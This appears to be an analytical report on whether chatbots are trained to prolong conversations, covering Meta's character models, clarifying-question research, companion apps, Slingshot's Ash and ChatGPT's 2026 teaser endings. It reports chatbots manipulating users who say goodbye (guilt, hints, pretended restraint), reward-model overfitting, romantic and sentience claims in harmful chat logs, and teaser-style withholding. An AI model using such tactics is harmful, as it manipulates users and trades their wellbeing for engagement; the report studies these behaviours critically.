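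It is impossible to tell how much p(continue) contributed to the gains, because Meta's A/B tests of individual changes did not compare training with and without it. They tested image generation, the choice of training prompts and the training algorithm. Some of those changes had nothing to do with withholding help. Letting users ask a character for pictures raised breadth by 1.7%, and the next version, in which characters could also send pictures unprompted, added another 2.1% along with other improvements. The annotators were also looking for engaging replies, so Meta would have been selecting for engagement even without p(continue).

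### The failure of version 12

On the measure Meta was training on, version 12 did better than any other version, winning 70.7% of the reward model's comparisons on user conversations. With real users, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth did not change. Version 12's win rate on internal conversations had dropped to 43.7%, so by that measure it was worse than the previous version.

Meta concluded that version 12 had overfitted. The reward model is reliable only for replies similar to those annotators have compared, and training had pushed the chatbot toward replies whose high ratings were unreliable. Meta decided to keep win rates below 65%, ideally around 60%, and to treat a large gap between the two kinds of conversation as a warning.

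Meta says that versions 13 to 15 kept within the limit, but it reports 68.1% for version 14 on user conversations. That version still had the largest gain in breadth, and version 11, which was also above 65%, succeeded too. Although one failure is not much to base a rule on, the gap between the two win rates looks like the better warning sign. It was 27 points for version 12 and about 11 for version 14.

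The reward model that misled Meta was trained on annotators' choices, so its failure is not specific evidence about continuation labels. But it does show that the live test was needed. If Meta had simply released the version its reward model scored highest, it would have released the one users liked less. The test could catch this mistake because it reduced engagement. A change that left problems unsolved and raised the number of messages would have looked like an improvement in depth.

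### What Meta checked for

Meta tracked a list of traits to catch unwanted habits. It measured the length of replies and how many contained lists or emojis, and it looked for stock phrases, templated answers and long, badly formatted blocks of text. It also tracked positive sentiment, preachiness, cooperation, violations of a character's instructions and refusals of harmless requests. The list does not include how often a character asked a question or gave an incomplete answer.

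In one experiment, Meta removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so that it could not favor emojis. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Questions at the end of replies could become more common in the same way, even if they did not affect the reward model's scores.

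Unnecessary refusals are the closest thing on the list to withheld help, and they became less common over the same months in which engagement grew. Meta's results table shows them falling from 48.8% in version 9 to 20.4% in version 15 on user conversations. The accompanying text gives much lower figures but also describes a fall. Replies also became about a third shorter between version 8 and version 15, from 68 tokens (words or parts of words) to 45, which could mean that they left things out or that they contained less padding.

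Meta also ran standard tests of knowledge and reasoning to check that the characters could still handle factual and practical questions. Version 14 scored 84.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly above the Llama model that Meta had started from. On a test of short programming tasks it scored 55.8%, compared with 86% for the original model. Training for social chat may therefore have reduced the characters' skill at practical work, but that is different from withholding help they could give. Because these tests only mark answers to single questions, they can't detect a character that could fix a formula but offers only the first step during a friendly conversation.

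Meta's characters are direct evidence that a company has used a continuation signal to train a chatbot for the public and selected new versions partly by how much people wrote. They provide almost no evidence about unsolved problems, because neither breadth nor depth measures whether someone who asked a character for help received it. This hardly matters for most conversations with a fictional character, but it matters more when users ask practical questions, which Meta expected often enough to test for.

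## Clarifying questions: when asking helps and when it delays

A clarifying question delays an answer the user has already asked for, unlike BlenderBot's small talk. Asking can still save time if the chatbot would otherwise have answered the wrong question.

### What a question costs and saves

A chatbot should ask a clarifying question only if it expects the answer to save more than the one turn that asking takes, where a turn is one message from the chatbot and the user's response. Suppose a user wants a formula that adds up overdue invoices but doesn't name her spreadsheet program. The chatbot's best guess has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a wrong guess would add two turns. Answering at once therefore adds 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 turns on average, which is less than the full turn a question would take, so the chatbot should answer. Another user wants a cover letter and has mentioned two very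 different jobs. A guess has a 50% chance of being wrong and would take three turns to correct, so answering at once adds 1.5 turns on average and the chatbot should ask which job the letter is for.

| Request | Turns lost on average by answering at once | Turns spent on a question | Better for the user | Produces more turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice formula | 0.2 | 1 | Answer | Ask |
| Cover letter | 1.5 | 1 | Ask | Guess |

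If a clarifying question adds one turn and a wrong guess adds two, the chatbot should ask only when its guess is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong guess adds ten turns, asking breaks even at a 10% chance of error. Some mistakes do harm beyond the extra turns, such as sending an email to the wrong client, and then a question can be worthwhile even when an error is unlikely.

*Value of Information* (2026) states the rule more generally:

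net value of a question = expected value of acting after the answer − value of acting now − c

Here c is the penalty for asking one question. The chatbot asks the question with the highest net value and stops when no question has a net value above zero. If the chatbot uses answers well, the expected gain from an answer can't be negative, since the chatbot can ignore an answer that doesn't help. A bonus for longer sessions turns c into a gain, so every question has a net value above zero and the chatbot never has a reason to stop asking. A continuation label has much the same effect.

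If a developer rewarded only the number of turns, the rule would reverse. The chatbot would get more reward for asking the needless question about the spreadsheet program and for skipping the useful one about the job, as the last column of the table shows.

The rule also explains why a chatbot shouldn't ask about everything it doesn't know. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who requests a picture of a family having breakfast. The chatbot doesn't know what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. The wood probably matters only if the picture is for something like a furniture catalog.

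In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) applied the rule to an assistant that plans household tasks. It satisfied users' preferences 13–15% better than a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked a fifth as many. When users could easily correct the assistant afterward, the method often had it act without asking. The chatbot in the invoice example could likewise give the most likely formula and name the program it is for.

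### Assistants that answer too early

If developers had trained general assistants strongly toward longer sessions, we would expect those assistants to ask many needless questions, but most studies have found that they ask too few.

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) studied grounding, the work people do in conversation to make sure they understand each other. The researchers took conversations from emotional support, English lessons and charity fundraising, and had GPT-3.5 write the expert's next message at each point. Its messages were 77.5% less likely than the human experts' to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgment such as "I see". In the support and fundraising conversations, it never asked a clarifying question.

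The training data probably explain this. In one widely used synthetic collection of preferences between replies, 13.77% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones. When Shaikh and colleagues trained a small model on these preferences, its use of clarifying questions moved further from the human experts' as training went on. Someone comparing two replies on their own can see that one contains an answer, but can't see the turns that a question would have saved. Such training works against any reward for longer sessions, so it is relevant to the argument's fifth premise, that nothing outweighs the gain.

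In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) analyzed real conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat. The assistants clarified in 2% of their turns, compared with 6% for users. But people playing the assistant in a third dataset also clarified in only 2% of turns, so a low rate alone doesn't prove that the chatbots asked too little. Better evidence is that users had to correct the chatbots far more often than they corrected the human assistants.

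The chatbots also gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. A chatbot that withheld help to prolong the session would give less than the user asked for.

Shaikh and colleagues tested several models on requests that seemed to need a clarifying or follow-up question, and the models asked one only 2.22% of the time. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because a program picked the requests by predicting how users would continue, and its predictions were only moderately better than chance. One of the requests was "What causes tailbone pain?", which a chatbot can usefully answer with a list of common causes before it asks anything.

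The harm from a wrong guess may go beyond the extra turns needed to correct it. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one math problem, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The user reveals only in later turns that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes.

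Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task and found that performance fell by an average of 39% when an instruction was split across several messages instead of given all at once. Putting all the pieces into a single message brought performance back to about 95% of the original level, so the wording of the pieces was not the main cause of the drop. The models tended to propose a full solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and keep relying on those assumptions after the user had supplied the facts. If a bad first guess can spoil the rest of the conversation, more clarifying questions are worth asking than a count of turns alone would suggest.

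The experiment did not test whether asking would have solved the problem, because a model that asked for everything it needed would still have received one piece per turn. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) also objects that the simulated users never corrected a model's wrong assumptions, though many real users would. It attributes the failures mainly to a mismatch between what users express and how models interpret it, and reports that rewriting the users' input recovered much of the lost performance.

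### Newer models

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models office tasks with missing information and a tool for asking the user. Over 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The first question came late, on average 43% of the way through the work for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude. By then, a wrong assumption could already have wasted many steps.

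*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models often recognize an ambiguous question and answer it anyway. Anthropic's Claude models asked for clarification most often, but even they asked less often when they had relevant documents.

Newer models can also ask efficiently. In a run recorded in *AM-Bench* (2026), GPT-Sol had to filter bank transactions and asked in a single message which company to look for, where to save the result and what format to use. Three separate messages would score higher on a session-length metric.

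These studies suggest it is unlikely that session-length rewards have already made general assistants ask many needless questions, but they don't show what would happen if a developer added such a reward. The reward might at first improve an assistant that asks too little, because some of the extra questions would be useful.

Instructing a chatbot to ask more questions can easily make it ask too many, though. When Shaikh and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 in the emotional-support conversations in their 2023 study, the share of its messages with a follow-up question rose from 11% to 42%, well above the human supporters' 28%. It also asked more clarifying questions, but not at the points where the human supporters had asked them.

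### CollabLLM: judging a reply by what follows

A developer can reward useful questions without rewarding long sessions. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to choose replies by their effect on the rest of the conversation. After a candidate reply, a second language model played the user and continued the conversation for up to two more turns. The researchers repeated this three times for each candidate and averaged the scores:

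score = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

The measure of task success depends on the task, for example whether the final code passes its tests. The token count measures how much text the user has to read and write, and λ sets the penalty per token. The last term is another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging and interactive the conversation was.

In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The original model immediately writes code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user had not requested. CollabLLM first asks about details such as how to split the text. A judge rating only the helpfulness of the immediate reply preferred the code. Both replies scored zero on immediate task success, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored higher when the rest of the conversation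 was simulated, since it led to code that passed every test.

CollabLLM's length penalty counts tokens instead of turns, so a short question is penalized less than a long wrong answer. The penalty is also capped at 1. For coding and math, λ was 0.0005, so the penalty reached that cap at 2,000 tokens and did not increase with further text. Even the best version of CollabLLM wrote an average of 2,370 tokens per math conversation in testing, so the penalty may often have been at its limit.

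The interactivity rating could also reward unnecessary questions, because the judge is instructed to give the top mark only to an assistant that asks all relevant questions. Even so, the trained model's conversations became shorter. In simulated math conversations, the best version wrote about 30% less than the original model and solved 16.5% of problems instead of 11%.

In the user study, 201 people wrote a document with one of three assistants: the original model, the same model with instructions to ask questions, or CollabLLM, which had learned from the results of its questions. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. It was also 15.6% faster than the model with instructions to ask, which had no such training and which one participant criticized for asking "the same questions over and over".

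The study required at least eight exchanges, so it can't show whether people would have finished in three if allowed. It still shows that a developer can judge whole conversations without favoring long ones. Unlike Chai's continuation label, CollabLLM's score rewarded the result and penalized the amount of text.

CollabLLM did ask too much on some tasks. Wu and colleagues tested it on questions about short stories, some of them ambiguous and some clear:

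| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when the question was clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% |
| Original Llama model | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 27.7% |

Whether the extra questions are worthwhile depends on how many requests are ambiguous. Given 100 ambiguous requests and 100 clear ones, CollabLLM asks about 37 more useful questions and 18 more needless ones than the original model. If each question adds one turn, the useful ones have to save an average of 1.5 turns each to offset the added turns. If nine out of ten requests are clear, they have to save 5.4. A model that asks at a sensible rate in document writing could therefore waste a lot of time when users ask simple factual questions.

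### Fewer questions and better results

Pranav M R and colleagues let people decide when to stop. They trained another small model, Qwen3-8B, by hiding details from picture descriptions and rewarding the model for the share it recovered. During training, it could ask only as many questions as there were hidden details, so a wasted question meant a missing detail. In simulation, the trained model recovered 78% of the details, compared with 28% for the untrained model using the same number of questions. Without asking anything, both recovered about 14%, so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guessing.

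The researchers then ran a preregistered study in which 76 people tried to recreate target pictures. The assistant kept asking questions, up to 15 per picture, until the person told it to go ahead.

| Average per picture | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |

The trained model's pictures were also closer to the targets, so a company that chose the assistant with more messages or minutes would release the worse one. The trained model's sessions had a higher word count, though, because it asked longer questions and got longer answers, so asking fewer questions did not reduce reading and typing.

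People may have stopped earlier because they had already communicated what mattered, as the researchers suggest, or because the longer questions tired them. The better pictures make the first explanation more likely. The study didn't test whether the model could decide when to stop asking, since the model asked a question at every turn. In simulations where the trained model could decide, it stopped too early and recovered fewer details.

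Researchers have also begun to directly measure how often models fail to stop asking questions. *When and What to Ask* (2026) counts the conversations in which a model asks another question after it already has everything it needs. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) penalizes each clarification and records how often a model reaches the maximum number of turns without answering. A developer who rewards a model for keeping conversations going could track both measures to see whether needless questions are becoming more common. Neither would detect a closing offer of more help, because it comes after the answer.

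### Tutors who hold back the answer

A tutor often deliberately withholds an answer. If a pupil asks for help with 3x + 5 = 20, the tutor may ask what the pupil could do to both sides to get rid of the 5. This lengthens the session, and in a log the exchange can look exactly like one in which a chatbot hands out an answer in pieces.

Whether the tutor's question is a partial answer depends on what the pupil needs. If she wants to learn to solve equations, being told that x is 5 doesn't teach her how, and the question may help her learn. An accountant who has to solve the same equation for a report due in ten minutes needs the number, so the same question can be a partial answer in that case.

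The rule for clarifying questions still applies if it counts later savings. Holding back an answer is worthwhile when the expected gain in what the learner can do afterward outweighs the extra turns. Suppose a pupil has ten similar equations to solve. A good tutor might spend six messages on the first, four on the second and two on the third, after which she can manage alone. That makes 12 messages, two more than a chatbot would use to give her each answer in a single message. A chatbot that withholds help to lengthen the session has no incentive to let her become independent, and could spend six messages on every equation, or 60 in all. An observer could not distinguish it from the tutor during the first equation, because both would spend six messages on it.

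A developer can tell whether a chatbot's hints teach pupils anything by testing whether pupils solve new problems without help, and by checking whether they need fewer hints as they go on. CollabLLM's scoring would miss the benefit of tutoring because it covers only the next two turns, and the benefit may not appear until an exam weeks later. A session-length reward would encourage the chatbot to hold back answers, but it would reward hints that taught nothing just as much as hints that helped.

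In the English lessons in the 2023 study by Shaikh and colleagues, teachers asked a clarifying question in 3.8% of their messages, compared with 0.6% for GPT-3.5 at the same points in the same lessons. When one student explained that she was the leader of her class, like a president or mayor, the teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?" The question checked what the student meant and gave her the English term. GPT-3.5 congratulated her on the responsibility. The study did not measure how much students learned, so it can't show whether the extra questions helped them.

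A tutoring chatbot could give the full answer whenever the learner asks for it. That would spare an accountant needless delay but also let a pupil skip the work her teacher wants her to do. A school might reasonably turn the option off for homework. A general assistant usually has no teacher to make that choice, so its provider should withhold answers only with evidence that the user wants to learn.

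## Companion and mental-health apps, where leaving can be the good outcome

A good therapist or tutor tries to help people manage on their own. A chatbot that helps someone through a bad month may lose that person as a user, and in the company's records this will look the same as someone leaving because the app didn't help. Companion apps face a smaller version of this problem whenever a user has talked long enough and ends the conversation.

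### Replies to a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion chatbots respond when a user says goodbye. They first checked whether users say goodbye at all. In logs from the chatbot Cleverbot, 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell such as "gtg". On Flourish, a wellness companion, the share was 11.5%. Users said goodbye more often in longer conversations.

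The researchers then tested Flourish and five other apps, using a language model, GPT-4o, in place of real users. It made small talk with a companion for four exchanges and then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two of them sorted the replies by hand. They counted a reply as manipulative if the chatbot did at least one of six things:

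- suggested that the user was leaving too soon
- hinted at something the user would miss
- claimed to be hurt by the departure
- pressed the user to answer a question
- talked as if it could physically stop the user
- ignored the goodbye altogether

None of Flourish's replies were manipulative, but 374 of the 1,000 replies from the other five apps were. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai.

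These figures are shares of goodbyes, and most conversations end without one. If users of the five apps say goodbye about as often as people did on Flourish or Cleverbot, a manipulative reply would appear in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations. The researchers also define manipulation broadly enough to include "You're leaving already?", which friends say to be polite.

Chai had the lowest rate of the five, even though it has published the clearest evidence of training on continuation labels. Neither Chai's current labels nor its competitors' are public, so this comparison is weak evidence of what causes such replies. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from training, developers' instructions or a side effect of fine-tuning. A model trained on enough fiction could also have picked up pleading from the characters.

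### Eighty seconds more

To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then send a farewell. Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to quit the app.

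| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 | 45.6 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 | 43.0 |
| Talks of restraining the user | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 | 73.8 |
| Presses for an answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 | 60.2 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 | 47.9 |
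| Claims to be hurt | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 | 70.0 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The most effective was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who got it sent about 16 times as many further messages as those who got a neutral goodbye, partly because hardly anyone writes again after a neutral one. This reply added 82 seconds to a 15-minute chat, or about 9%. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, it worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

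Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In the follow-up, people who got the hint after a 15-minute chat rated their curiosity at 68 out of 100, compared with 52 in the neutral group, but they expected no more enjoyment from continuing (57 against 58). In the first experiment, anger also helped explain why people sent more messages, though not why they stayed longer.

The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant wrote again after a manipulative reply. About three-quarters of these participants repeated that they were leaving, many politely. One, whom Jessie had pretended to grab by the arm, offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST". A continuation label with K = 1 would mark Jessie's reply as good in all 250 conversations, even if the user's next message was a second goodbye. With K = 2, a single repeated goodbye would not be enough. The hint was the only reply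 that drew more than two further messages on average, so it would probably be labeled good most often under K = 2.

The hint also didn't make people more inclined to quit, although they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. When the chatbot claimed to be hurt or to restrain the user, the intention to quit rose by more than 20 points. The hint may therefore be a way to lengthen sessions without driving users away, which the argument about session length depends on. But participants were rating a single exchange in an imaginary app. Someone who hears "one more thing" every night might tire of it, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone quit.

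The experiments are strong evidence that one reply can prolong a session the user has decided to end. They do not show that a chatbot withheld a solution, because nobody brought Jessie a problem to solve. The researchers also did not record whether the "one more thing" was worth hearing.

### Romantic messages in long conversations

Fifteen minutes with a stranger is too short for much attachment to develop. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examines the other extreme, using 391,562 messages from 19 users who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many of the users came from a support group, and the researchers kept only logs that showed signs of delusion. A language model labeled each message for traits such as romantic interest, and its labels agreed moderately well with the researchers' own.

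The study mentioned earlier linked romantic messages to conversations that went on more than twice as long, but this is a correlation in a small group selected because something had gone wrong. The study had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm.

The method also can't show that the romance came before the conversations grew long. It compares messages at the same relative position in their conversations. A message halfway through a 200-message conversation has 100 still to come, while one halfway through an 80-message conversation has 40. The comparison therefore mostly shows that romantic messages occur in longer conversations. Some conversations may have become romantic because they had already gone on for hours.

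In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. If this behavior keeps people talking, a company that selected replies for session length might end up selecting for it, but there is no way to tell from the logs whether any company did.

Some of these users needed help from outside the conversation. In 69 messages, they expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and the chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred them to outside help in only 56.4% of cases. A reply that persuades someone to phone a crisis line may end the session and so score badly on a session-length metric.

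### How Slingshot AI selects Ash's instructions

Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by the company Slingshot AI, is meant for people who do have a problem to solve. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe how the company improves Ash's system prompt, the standing instructions that guide the chatbot in every conversation. Each round has four steps:

1. Slingshot runs Ash with the current prompt and collects conversations from real users.
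2. A group of AI agents searches the conversations for patterns, writes code to count them, and drafts new prompts.
3. Clinical experts review the drafts, and Slingshot tests one to three of them against the current prompt in an A/B test lasting about 48 hours.
4. Slingshot rules out any draft that does worse on automated checks for safety violations and sycophancy, meaning flattery or excessive agreement. It then adopts the remaining draft with the largest gain in next-day retention, or keeps the current prompt if none improves on it.

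Next-day retention measures whether people come back, not how long they talk. Someone who gets help in two messages and returns the next day counts as much as someone who talks for two hours and returns, so the metric doesn't directly reward Ash for dragging out a conversation. But it does reward anything that brings people back, whether or not they still need help.

Over eight rounds, the measured gains compound to 29.4%. That figure is too high, because picking the best result from several noisy tests tends to pick one that got lucky. Zhu and colleagues correct for this by pulling each winner's gain toward the average of all 19 drafts they tested, which was 1.02%:

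adjusted gain = 1.02% + b × (measured gain − 1.02%)

The factor b lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller for noisier tests. In the last round, the winner's measured gain was 6.53% and b was 0.27, so the adjusted gain is about 2.5%. With this correction, the total gain is 13.2% (95% interval 4.4% to 22.7%). If 30 of every 100 users came back the next day before the first round of tests, about 34 would do so after the last.

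The checks in the fourth step led Slingshot to reject at least one draft. That draft, from the fourth round, told Ash to be brief. It did acceptably on retention, but 13.78% of its messages were sycophantic, compared with 2.72% under the current prompt. In rejecting it, Slingshot put another goal ahead of engagement, although neither check measures whether users got better.

The published excerpts from the final prompt contain little that would prolong a conversation for its own sake. Under these instructions, Ash should give practical advice when a user asks for it, and should not look for deeper meaning in a complaint about a dog that pees on the floor. If a user wants to pause, Ash should accept this without asking another probing question. Selecting for retention evidently didn't prevent Slingshot from adopting these instructions, and may have favored them, though the authors chose which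 excerpts to publish.

### Do people return because Ash helps?

Zhu and colleagues give three reasons for using retention instead of symptom scores. Slingshot can log retention automatically, whereas questionnaires burden users and miss many who leave. People who use Ash more also show greater improvement in depression. Finally, the company can't measure long-term effects unless enough users keep returning. They acknowledge that retention is a convenient substitute for the outcomes they ultimately care about, which take too long to measure in each test.

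The first reason is weaker than it sounds. Retention data has no gaps because it counts every departure as a loss, whether the user has recovered or given up on Ash. Intercom also treats all customers who go silent alike, but it counts their silence as a resolution.

The second reason comes from *Engagement Phenotypes for a Sample of 102,684 AI Mental Health Chatbot Users* (Wolfe, Su and colleagues, 2026). Just over half of those users dropped out early. Only 298, about 0.3%, completed a standard depression questionnaire at the start and again after three weeks. They improved by about half a standard deviation, and heavier users improved more. The researchers found a similar pattern among 23,813 users whose depression scores they predicted with a model. The heaviest users improved by 0.54 standard deviations and the early dropouts by 0.13.

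*Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,284 Ash users for four weeks. Those who used the app on more days reported better sleep, relationships and life satisfaction, after adjusting for their starting levels. The association was small, with ten more days of use corresponding to 0.27 points more life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. The number of messages users sent did not significantly predict any of these outcomes, and the paper suggests encouraging regular visits instead of long conversations. But the estimates for messages were in the same direction as those for days, so the study doesn't show that longer conversations are useless.

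Neither study had a control group, and people often start using such an app when they feel especially bad, so some would have improved anyway. Those who felt better may have had more energy to keep using it. The four-week study also included only users who completed a questionnaire in the app at the end, and half of them had used Ash on at least 19 of the 28 days. Van Swearingen and colleagues point out that people may have dropped out because they felt very unwell, or because they felt well enough to stop. An earlier pilot, *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025), found that the link between engagement and symptoms varied with how much users had improved.

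A short formula shows when retention rewards recovery. Let r be the share of users who recover, s the share of recovered users who keep using the app, and u the share of other users who do:

retention = r × s + (1 − r) × u

Helping more people recover raises retention only if s, the share of recovered users who stay, is larger than u, the share of other users who stay. In the Ash studies, users who stayed had improved more, which suggests that s is larger, at least among the users the studies could measure. But a prompt can also raise both s and u by giving everyone a reason to return, without helping anyone recover.

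The table uses invented numbers to compare three prompts in two scenarios. Under the first two prompts, 40% of users who have not recovered keep using the app in both scenarios, while 60% of recovered users keep using it in the first scenario and 30% in the second. The third prompt is no more helpful than the current one, but it has a hook that raises each of these shares by five percentage points.

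| Prompt | Users who recover | Retention if recovered users stay more often | Retention if recovered users stay less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current prompt | 30% | 46% | 37% |
| More helpful prompt | 40% | 48% | 36% |
| Current prompt with a hook | 30% | 51% | 42% |

Ranking prompts by retention puts the hook first in both scenarios. If recovered users tend to leave, it also puts the more helpful prompt last. Slingshot's checks would catch the hook only if it involved flattery or a safety violation.

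Recovery probably causes fewer departures on the first day than later, because few people get over depression overnight. But many people come to these apps with everyday troubles, and someone who wanted advice about a quarrel may have no reason to return the next day. For users with lasting problems, one return visit suggests that the first conversation didn't put them off, but it is weak evidence that they will get better.

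### A trial that follows the people who leave

A trial could separate these explanations by measuring symptoms in all users, including those who stop using the app. Slingshot would randomly assign new users to the original prompt or to the one it selected for retention. Researchers would contact all of them outside the app after four and eight weeks, ask about their symptoms, and ask those who had left why. They would then compare the two groups as originally assigned, including the people who had left.

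If the new prompt kept more users and the whole group's symptoms improved more, retention would have been a good guide to improvement. If it kept more users but symptoms were the same, the prompt would only have made people use Ash more. The worst result would have been more users still on the app and fewer who had recovered and left.

A second random assignment could test whether using Ash more often helps. Half of the users in each group would get reminders to open the app. If the reminders increased use but not recovery, the link between use and recovery in the Ash studies would more likely exist because users who were recovering kept using the app.

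Other researchers have already done parts of this. In a trial of Therabot, another mental-health chatbot, participants completed tests at the start and after four and eight weeks, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders*. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes experiments on chatbots that seek a relationship with the user. In one, 86.5% of 1,506 participants came back for a follow-up after a month. These participants came from an online research panel, though, and people who have abandoned an app would be harder to reach.

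Ash has enough users for such a trial, which would need answers from roughly 1,600 people per group to detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation in symptoms. Slingshot's policy is a bigger obstacle because it forbids keeping users on a prompt that the company strongly believes is worse. That rule is reasonable for an app with vulnerable users, but the company judges prompts largely by retention, the measure the trial would test. Slingshot could instead compare two prompts that clinicians consider equally good, only one of which it had selected for retention.

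## ChatGPT's closing offers and the teasers of March 2026

In the companion-app experiments, the reply that worked best at keeping people in the conversation was a promise of "one more thing". In March 2026, ChatGPT users complained that its answers had started to end in much the same way. Unlike the people who chatted with Jessie, many of them had asked a practical question, and ChatGPT was offering a better answer if they sent another message.

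### From questions to teasers

ChatGPT had been making closing offers for some time. Tom's Guide's *Chatbait is the new clickbait* lists typical ones, such as "Want me to create a shorter summary?" and an offer to draft a reply the user can send. The article calls them an engagement strategy but cites no document, test or company source for the claim. Each offer proposes new work and leaves the original answer intact.

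In April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company made GPT-4o, a model then widely used in ChatGPT, "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". Closing offers would fit that description, though OpenAI didn't mention them. Four days later, OpenAI withdrew its latest update to GPT-4o because the model had become too agreeable, so the April change may not explain what later models did.

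On 3 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, an update to the model ChatGPT users relied on most. Complaints followed within weeks. An article reposted on longform.social describes ChatGPT's closing offers changing from questions that seemed to demand an answer to statements beginning "If you'd like" or "If you want". In one, ChatGPT offered to reveal "the one big NYC condo tax deduction many owners miss". The writer found the new endings easier to skip, but accepted the offers more often than not.

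elDiarioAR's *¿ChatGPT te hace clickbait?* collected more examples from Reddit, where most users blamed GPT-5.3 Instant. One wrote that people had already called the old follow-up questions chatbait, but that the new endings really deserved the name. TechRadar's *ChatGPT vous bombarde de questions après chaque réponse ?* also mentions GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI released on 5 March with the promise of "less back and forth".

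The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), prints answers from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 to the same four requests, so it also shows how each model ended its replies.

| Request | How GPT-5.2 ended | How GPT-5.3 ended |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory of a very long archery shot | Asked whether this was for a game, a story, physics or real archery | Asked for the distance and type of bow, and offered a detailed model |
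| Biggest baseball signing and its long-term importance | Offered to discuss whether the deal helps or "quietly undermines" competitive balance | Offered to explain a quiet offseason, "an interesting signal about MLB's next phase" |
| Why the user can't find love in San Francisco | Asked for the user's age range and what keeps going wrong | Offered "a sharper take" and asked which of four problems the user had |
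| A short poem about a retiring mailman | No offer | No offer |

Six of the eight replies invite another message, three from each model. ChatGPT was therefore already using "If you want" before GPT-5.3, though OpenAI picked these examples to illustrate other improvements, so they can't show how common such endings were. OpenAI commented on the replies' tone and relevance but not on their endings.

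The baseball answers also show that an offer after a full answer can be hard to tell from a teaser. The user had asked why the signing mattered for the sport's longer-term outlook, and a signal about the next phase of Major League Baseball, or a threat to competitive balance, is part of that question. But both replies were already long, and a reader could reasonably have stopped there.

On 16 March, thirteen days after the launch, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that "reduces teaser-style phrasing", giving as examples "If you want…", "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…". The note confirms that ChatGPT had used these endings and that OpenAI considered them worth reducing, but it does not include their cause or how often they appeared.

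### When an offer holds back part of the answer

An offer after a full answer can save time by sparing most users a detailed section they don't want to read. Suppose the section takes 30 seconds to read and one user in ten wants it. Including it wastes an average of 27 seconds per user. Offering it instead takes an average of three seconds, because everyone spends two seconds reading the offer and one in ten spends another ten seconds accepting it.

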